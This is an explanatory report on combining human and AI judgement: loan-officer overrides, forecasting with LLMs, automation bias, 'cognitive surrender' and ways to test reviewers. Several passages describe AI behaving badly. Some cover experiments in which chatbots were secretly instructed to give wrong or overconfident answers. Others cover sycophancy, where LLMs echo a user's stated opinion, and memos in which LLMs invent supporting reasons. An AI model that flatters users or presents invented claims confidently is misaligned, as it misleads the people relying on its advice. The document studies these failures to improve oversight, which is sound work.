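The officers' changes reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, compared with following the AI. They increased profit on 52% of the loans, so the average loss on the others must have been larger than the average gain. Officers did better when their notes recorded facts that are hard to put in a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower. They did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or didn't know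 the borrower's industry. Their decisions were also slightly worse in the half hour before dinner.

The average may understate the officers' value. It covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any bad loans that the AI recommended and the officers turned down. The lender had tried using AI alone but brought people back because, after regulators capped interest rates, the AI rejected so many applicants that the business could not grow. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved.

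### Letting the model make the final forecast

People can contribute private information without making the final decision. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a model on company reports and economic data to predict share prices a year ahead. A second version that also received human analysts' forecasts was more accurate in 55.8% of cases, so the analysts knew something useful even though the model determined how much weight their forecasts got.

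The published version of the study covers 2001 to 2018. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), the AI alone beat the analysts in 54.5% of forecasts, and the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The AI did best when there was a lot of public information to read. Analysts did best on companies whose value lay in research or skilled staff, and on those at risk of financial distress, which would include a manufacturer with falling orders. But the study's models are much older than today's LLMs, which can interpret many more kinds of document, so the analysts' advantage may have shrunk.

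Many office workers now use AI more loosely, chatting with an LLM and then deciding for themselves. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in November 2023 with 991 people recruited online, who forecast six quantities, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. People who had help from GPT-4 Turbo made errors 24% to 28% smaller than those of a control group, which had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

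An assistant that researchers had told to be overconfident and ignore base rates improved people's forecasts about as much as one told to reason like a superforecaster. When asked directly how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in a month, the biased assistant gave a figure 471% too high. But its users were no less accurate on that question than the control group, so they can't simply have copied its answer. A question about Bitcoin strongly affected the comparison between the two assistants. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the superforecaster assistant and 29% with the biased one.

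*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment does not isolate what caused the gain. The experiment also tested whether assistance helps people, not whether people improve the model's forecasts. Since the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, most people with such an assistant might do better by accepting its answer.

There is little evidence on newer models. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 26 three-person teams, 14 of which could use one of four LLMs, and concludes that the people mattered more than the choice of model. Some participants adopted the LLM's answer with little thought, some used it to check their own guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. These habits were associated with the participants' abilities, so the study can't show that teaching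 everyone the best habit would work.

Having people and LLMs forecast independently may be the safer way to combine their judgments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16 and found that mixed groups beat both all-human and all-LLM groups. The LLMs were more accurate individually, but the people's answers were more varied.

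### Accuracy and legitimacy

People may have good reasons to want a human decision even when a model is more accurate. A defendant may reasonably expect to be jailed only by someone who has heard their side, and voters can't remove a model from office as they can a minister. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that AI should complement policymakers' judgement, not replace it, because policy involves ethical choices for which governments must answer. These reasons concern who has the right to decide, so evidence that a model is more accurate can't refute them.

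But such evidence can show how much harm human control can do. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judges' overrides led to about 24 extra cases of misconduct per 1,000 released defendants. The public might accept that harm to keep humans in control. Officials should not hide it behind an untested claim that human control also makes the decisions more accurate.

Making someone accountable does not necessarily improve their judgement either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to normal, and misconduct barely changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that advice to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in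 borderline cases. Her results suggest that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed it can share the blame if something goes wrong.

A human decision is also hardly more legitimate than an automated one if the person making it can't change the result. Explaining an irregular income to an official helps a welfare recipient only if the official can cancel the debt, rather than just read out the software's answer. Sometimes people have more real control if they set the rules and hear appeals, and leave routine cases to software.

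### Choosing who decides

An organisation has four basic arrangements to choose from.

| Arrangement | How it works | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Software decides, and people set the rules and hear appeals | The model beats the pair in tests, people rarely have extra information, and mistakes are reversible |
| Human alone | People decide without the model | The model is untested on such cases, or tests show that it adds nothing |
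| Model first | A person sees the output and then decides | The person can check for specific facts that the model lacks, or has no time for a full judgement |
| Human first | A person records a judgement before seeing the output | Both are about equally accurate and make different mistakes |

It can choose between them in five steps:

1. Decide whether a person must make the decision for reasons of law or legitimacy. If so, rule out the model alone and use accuracy to choose among the other three.
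2. Test the people, the model and the possible combinations on similar cases, assigned at random where this is safe. Comparing the pair only with unassisted people is not enough.
3. Study the disagreements. If the people were right because of a fact that staff could record, such as a cancelled order, add it to the model's inputs.
4. Choose the arrangement with the lowest total cost, counting staff time and the harm from each kind of mistake.
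5. Record every override with its reason, and score overrides separately for each person.

The last step takes patience because a few overrides can't reliably separate skill from luck. Suppose a fraud investigator overrules a model on yes-or-no cases and the bank later learns who was right. An investigator who is right in 12 of 20 overrides may have no skill, since someone guessing would do at least that well 25% of the time. Getting at least 60 of 100 right by guessing would happen only about 3% of the time. To score an underwriter's refusals, the bank could approve a random sample of the refused applicants for small loans and see how many repay.

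For yes-or-no decisions, the human-first arrangement has a simple form that needs no weights. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, have a person and a model decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When all three are 80% accurate and make independent errors, the result is right 89.6% of the time:

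64% + 32% × 80% = 89.6%

The method of Berger and colleagues takes an average of 1.32 people per case. A majority vote of three people would be just as accurate but would take an average of 2.32, even if the third person voted only to break a tie. On six sets of real decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

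The method helps less when the person and the model make the same mistakes, because they then agree on a wrong answer and nobody else reviews the case. It can also be slightly less accurate than the model alone when the model is much better than the people. If the model were 95% accurate and the people still 80%, the method would be 94.4% accurate.

The human-first arrangement fits the $100 million loan best. The committee has time to form its own view, and its members may know things about the manufacturer that the model doesn't. After combining its estimate with the model's, the committee should depart from the result only for a specific fact that neither estimate includes, such as an order cancelled that morning. A member's general unease about the manufacturer doesn't justify another adjustment, because the committee's 15% estimate already reflects that unease.

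## Why people accept wrong output

A credit committee can correct a model's mistake only if someone notices it, and people often miss mistakes even when the evidence is clearly visible.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on wrong advice, for example when the committee accepts a low default forecast even though the accounts show falling orders. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when a risk officer never looks at the manufacturer because the monitoring software raised no warning.

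### Wrong instructions and missed events in a flight simulator

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified aircraft simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

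The table shows the average number of events that each group handled correctly, calculated from the published averages.

| Type of event | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct instructions | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid did more good than harm. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would stop being useful if it failed on more than about 20% of events. But this calculation counts every event equally, and one missed engine fire could outweigh all the gains.

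The students underestimated the aid, believing on average that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, even though they could have seen that these were wrong by glancing at the gauges or map. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, pairs did no better than students working alone, so a committee can't assume that extra members will catch what one person misses.

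*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains such errors mainly in terms of attention. Both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

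Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots were likely to "remember" seeing evidence that they had expected but that was not there. An underwriter who sincerely reports checking a model's output may therefore be wrong, so a bank needs better evidence than the underwriter's memory.

### A chatbot with secret instructions

The simulator's aid gave only short alerts, whereas a chatbot can also give reasons for a wrong answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people respond to such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. The paper introduced the term "cognitive surrender", which Man Group's investment chief has since used to warn investors.

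Participants answered seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o could consult it as much as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

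The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a loss of 14 points (15 in the paper's summary).

These averages include the many problems on which people never consulted the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they received. They rejected another 19.7% and solved the problem correctly, and rejected the remaining 7.1% but still got the problem wrong.

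Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every problem, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

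| Condition | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with access | Wrong answers followed when consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 51.3% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 38.9% | 72.3% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

The 51.3% is a simple average of the results with correct and wrong answers. In the second and third experiments, the figures without the chatbot come from only one problem per person.

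Time pressure made people less accurate, but they followed the AI's wrong answers about as often as before. Pay and feedback roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were generally less likely to.

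### When deferring makes sense

Even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time, access to it raised average accuracy in four of the five conditions. People did so badly on their own that they gained more from its correct answers than they lost from its wrong ones. If the chatbot is right with probability p, the first experiment's figures imply that access helps when:

71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) > 45.8, or p > 36%

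The threshold is higher for someone who is good at the task. Suppose an underwriter is right 80% of the time when working alone, 95% when a model gives correct advice, and 40% when it gives wrong advice. The model then helps only if it is right more than 73% of the time.

Shaw and Nave say cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about their work, makes the same point about structured, well-defined tasks. The participants also had no reason to suspect someone had told the chatbot to mislead them.

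But trust in a normally accurate chatbot doesn't fully explain the results. Participants who received feedback could see that following the chatbot often led to wrong answers, but they still followed 57.7% of its mistakes. Many of these problems are also easy to check. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is too much.

How far these results apply to professionals is uncertain. About two-thirds of the participants were online volunteers, and even those who could earn money had little at stake. An underwriter, by contrast, has training and access to records, and could lose their job over a mistake. The chatbot's wrong answers also matched the mistakes people tend to make on their own, which probably made them harder to reject than random mistakes.

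However, underwriters often have no quick way to check an answer. They can't do a simple calculation to find that a 7% default forecast should be 15%. The studies of pilots suggest that experience does not remove the problem, but the 73.2% rate is not an estimate of how often bank staff follow wrong advice.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Good judgement sometimes means admitting that you don't know. An intelligence analyst, for example, may need to tell a commander that nobody knows what a ship is carrying. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit this.

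In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so following its advice could not improve people's results.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

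Later experiments added money. In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. One experiment also reminded people of these stakes before every question:

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
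| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. People then declined to answer only 1% of the time without money at stake and 7% with it.

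False confidence may explain this behaviour better than carelessness. These payments made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so answering would have seemed worthwhile, but only 17% of their answers were correct. People without AI reported an average of 37.7.

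Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same film questions correctly, so current AI would mislead people less often than these experiments suggest. The experiments are better evidence of how people are affected when AI does mislead them. Someone who would have left a question open may instead answer it wrongly and with confidence, and colleagues then have no sign that the question needs more research.

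### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment on a military task (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from pictures that hid some of their features. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then saw advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

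People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The estimated rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make staff more likely to defer to AI than no training would.

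These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how often people deferred to the AI, not how often it misled them. The estimate for people who know the most about AI also rests on few participants, since only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. In the comparison group, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%).

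The cadets' training may have taught them to look for evidence that a system is reliable. But they also had less need of advice, because they got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the comparison group. The cadets were students, and a seven-second exercise can't reproduce the pressure of a real attack.

### Rejecting good advice

In the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, people reject an algorithm's advice even with good evidence that it is more accurate. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Shaw and Nave note that this preference is common in structured tasks.

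Giving up on a model after one mistake is usually a bad rule. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an underwriter 80%. The model has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An underwriter who then ignores it will make about 20 mistakes in the next 100 cases, compared with about ten if they had followed the model.

Whether people reject a good AI system or accept a bad one may depend partly on how soon they see its mistakes. If an LLM gets the name of a manufacturer applying for a loan wrong, the lending committee may stop trusting it immediately, although the slip is weak evidence about the quality of its forecast. If the LLM badly underestimates the chance that the manufacturer will default, the committee may not find out for a year and may keep relying on it until then.

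Rejecting a correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down the passenger flight Iran Air 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Experienced professionals reject good advice too. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A bank that only tells its staff to be more sceptical of AI could lead them to reject more good advice.

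### What makes LLM output hard to doubt

If a scoring model returns a 7% chance of default, the underwriter knows the number needs explaining. An LLM can add three fluent paragraphs about strong cash flow and loyal customers, even if the forecast is wrong. Those reasons may be true but unimportant, or the LLM may have invented them, and the underwriter can't tell which from the quality of the writing.

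Style alone can affect how people judge advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults personal finance advice in three styles: those of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum. The facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation were the same in all three.

Participants preferred the planner's style to the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. The differences were modest, at 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, and most remained when the advice had no label. People also rated the AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher in overall quality when it carried the planner's label than when it had none.

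Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, analysed what appears to be the same experiment and found that an expert label mainly made people think the source was more knowledgeable. Participants rated the advice but made no financial decisions, and the researchers did not test whether people would follow bad advice. But the results suggest that an LLM's advice would seem more trustworthy if it were written in a planner's style, just as the false report about a Chinese ship may have seemed more trustworthy because it was in the standard intelligence format.

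LLMs also tend to agree with the view a user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy. Training that rewards answers people like can encourage it. If a committee member writes "I think this borrower is sound" and asks for an assessment, the reply may partly repeat the member's opinion.

Suppose the member thinks there is a 70% chance that the borrower is sound. An independent model says "sound" for 90% of sound borrowers and 30% of unsound ones. Its agreement should raise the member's estimate to:

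(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 87.5%

If the member states an opinion first, the model might rate 95% of sound borrowers and 85% of unsound ones as sound. Its agreement should then raise the estimate to only about 72%. The two replies could be identical, so the member may find them equally reassuring.

LLMs also give fewer signs of doubt than a human adviser, who might hesitate or say that a question is outside their field. Shaw says in the Wharton Executive Education article that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely says that a subject is outside its area. A memo may state in the same tone that the manufacturer has renewed a contract, whether the model read this in a company filing or made it up.

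### Workload and blame

Some over-reliance comes from the job rather than the person. An underwriter with 40 files to review in a day can't check every figure. Parasuraman and Manzey's review implies that such an underwriter is likely to miss problems the software doesn't flag.

A very reliable system can make people more likely to accept wrong output. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If one in 200 memos contains a serious error, someone who reads five a week will come across one about every nine months, and long before then may start to see careful checking as a waste of time.

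Staff may also wrongly assume that the software does the checking for them, as some at Central Command did before the strike on the school in Minab. Standard procedures can also lead people to accept wrong output. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of using the automated settings by default.

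Fear of blame can make people follow advice they believe is wrong. People tend to blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for equal harm caused by action, and accepting a recommendation can feel like inaction. An override can usually be traced to a specific person, while someone who follows the model can say they followed procedure.

For example, suppose an underwriter expects five times as much blame for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong recommendation. If q is the chance that the model is wrong, overriding leads to less expected blame only when:

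5 × (1 − q) < q, or q > 83%

If accepting a wrong recommendation costs the bank as much as overriding a correct one, the bank would want underwriters to override the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. But an underwriter may accept a recommendation even when 70% sure that it is wrong.

Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to stop them from accepting wrong output. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots, it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

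## Designing a review that catches errors

To find out whether its reviewers catch a model's mistakes, a bank has to measure separately the share of wrong recommendations they reject and the share of right recommendations they accept. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. A reviewer who decides by coin toss scores about 50% on both.

### Measuring a reviewer

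Counting how often reviewers agree with the model is easier, but that figure can look good even when the review is useless. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, ten of them wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them.

| | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones kept | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 100 |
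| Reviewer B | 0 of 10 | 80 of 90 | 90% | 80 |

Asking reviewers how much they trust the model isn't a very good way to find out whether they will catch its errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often and used the underlying evidence slightly less. But following advice more often can mean following more good advice, more bad advice or both.

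Some researchers use a stricter pair of measures, which count only cases where the person and the AI started with different answers and one of them was right. The first is how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's answer, and the second is how often people who were right kept their own. About half of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used these measures. A bank can calculate them only if reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's.

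An experiment with 240 people shows why both the share of wrong advice rejected and the share of right advice kept matter. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only its recommendation rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and kept 67.8% of the right advice. A group that also saw explanations and the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical data kept more of the right advice (77.4%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%).

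Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, rather than because their judgement improved. They would have reached 75% by always following it. Across all the groups, overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this kind of checking as signal detection, the problem of picking a faint signal out of noise. In this approach, how well reviewers can tell right output from wrong is separate from how much evidence they need before objecting. The extra information about the cars made people less willing to object but no better at telling good advice from bad.

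Professionals can also fail to reject discriminatory advice from an AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which banking and recruitment staff in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

These measures suit a recommendation that is simply right or wrong, but an LLM's memo may contain 20 claims, and an underwriter might accept its conclusion while rejecting half of its reasons. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests also tracking whether people open the sources, and inserting deliberate errors to test whether people catch them.

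### When a review does more harm than good

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 recommendations a day, of which four (2%) are wrong. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the 196 sound recommendations, they would correct an average of 1.2 errors a day and introduce 9.8 new ones.

If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of errors caught and f the share of sound recommendations overturned, the review helps only when:

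e × c × (harm from an uncaught error) > (1 − e) × f × (harm from a spoiled case)

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, some obvious improvements are not enough.

| Change | Fixed per day | Spoiled per day | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 9.8 | −8.6 |
| The reviewer catches every error | 4.0 | 9.8 | −5.8 |
| The reviewer overturns only 0.5% of sound cases | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| A second person rules on each objection and is right 90% of the time | 1.1 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

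Even a reviewer who caught every error would do more harm than good by wrongly objecting to sound cases, which are far more common. A second person checking the objections would have only 11 a day to examine, so they could spend longer on each. The original review would also be worthwhile if the model were wrong more than about 14% of the time.

The review can be worthwhile even if it spoils more cases than it corrects, provided an uncaught error does more than about 8.2 times as much harm as a spoiled case. Suppose all 200 recommendations are to approve loans like those in the earlier example, where a default loses $6,000 and a repaid loan earns $500. The review then prevents $7,200 a day in losses from defaults and gives up $4,900 in earnings from good loans, a gain of $2,300 before the reviewer's pay. If all 200 recommendations were to refuse loans and the reviewer's error rates stayed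 the same, the bank would gain $600 a day from the corrections and lose $58,800 on bad loans.

Spotting an error also helps only if the reviewer acts on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

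### Making people think first

One remedy is to make people think about a case before they can accept the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and replace it. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

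When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation agreed with it. The three designs reduced this to 48%, with no clear difference between them. They also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% among people without AI.

Accuracy across all the questions was almost the same, 56% with the immediate suggestion and 57% with the three designs. This implies that when the AI was right, the designs reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67%. If a bank saw the same effects with a model that was wrong only 2% of the time, the designs would cause far more errors on the cases the model got right than they prevented on the cases it got wrong. But the 72% and 67% figures are calculated from rounded averages, and the effect may not apply to underwriters because the participants were online workers choosing food.

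The delay also adds up to 100 minutes a day if a reviewer spends thirty seconds on each of 200 cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, suggests recording a judgement first for tasks that are not urgent (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). This approach suits the credit committee better than someone clearing fraud alerts.

### Rewarding people for catching errors

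Accepting bad advice can be rational for a reviewer even when it is bad for the bank. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple rule. A person who gains γ from a right answer, loses β from a wrong one and spends effort worth λ on working it out will accept the AI's answer if:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − λ/(γ + β)

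Suppose an underwriter values a right answer at 10 points, a wrong one at −10 and the effort at 2. The last term is then 2/20, or 10 percentage points, so an underwriter who would be right 85% of the time has reason to accept a model that is right only 76% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. The control group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to classify the image themselves. A third group earned 3p, plus 6p if they had chosen to classify the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

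| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Answers accepted from the AI without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image mostly changed what people clicked. They often chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway, and some admitted doing this for the money. The targeted bonus directed effort to the right images, but it also made the work slower and more mentally demanding. The targeted bonus also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated.

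A bank that paid underwriters for each override would probably get more overrides, including bad ones. It would do better to reward correct decisions on test cases that include both wrong and sound recommendations.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Attempts to direct reviewers' attention by showing them how confident the model is have had disappointing results so far. Raees and Papangelis list displays of AI uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect, and in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a message about the AI's confidence made no clear difference. A confidence score can't help if the model is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, and a reviewer may not know what to do differently at 80% than at 90%.

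Explanations often persuade people without helping them find mistakes. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of right advice people kept from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off for explanations that used examples. These made people more likely to adopt right advice than explanations based on the AI's input features did, but less likely to resist wrong advice than no explanation did.

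An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made the mistake easy to spot. However, only 15 of the 286 participants saw the explanations designed to make mistakes most obvious. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations to the underlying data made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate.

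For the manufacturer's loan, a link to the page of the accounts that lists outstanding orders would therefore help more than three paragraphs about strong demand, because a committee member could check the figure in a minute.

But links to sources don't show what a memo leaves out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47% of the summaries contained invented material and 3.45% left something out. A credit committee could confirm every citation in a memo and still miss a cancelled order that the memo didn't mention. Someone needs to search for important facts before reading the memo, or compare it with a checklist of what it should cover.

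### A second model as critic

A second model can do some of that searching. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

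Litvak did not count false alarms, and too many of them could make such a critic useless. If a second model objects to 90% of the wrong recommendations in the reviewer's daily 200 and to 20% of the sound ones, it will raise about 43 objections, fewer than four of them correct. If the bank tells the model to argue against every recommendation, as Citadel's investment teams use AI to challenge their ideas, it will raise 200, and the reviewer won't be able to use the presence of an objection to distinguish wrong recommendations from sound ones.

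People may also treat any disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on the AI less when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis still count second opinions among the remedies that helped. Both findings can be true, because relying on the AI less in general helps people who were relying on it too much.

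A bank can get more from a critic by asking for specific claims that someone can check. A warning that demand may weaken applies to almost any manufacturer, but an underwriter can check a claim that the memo omits a customer that provided 30% of last year's sales.

### Planting errors

Organisations could test their reviewers the way airports test baggage screeners. X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a real bag, and the screener then learns whether they spotted it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this method measures performance and provides feedback that screeners would otherwise rarely get. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows, and proposes similar tests for people who approve AI agents'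 proposals.

Planting errors also means that reviewers come across them more often. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people search less and are less willing to report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

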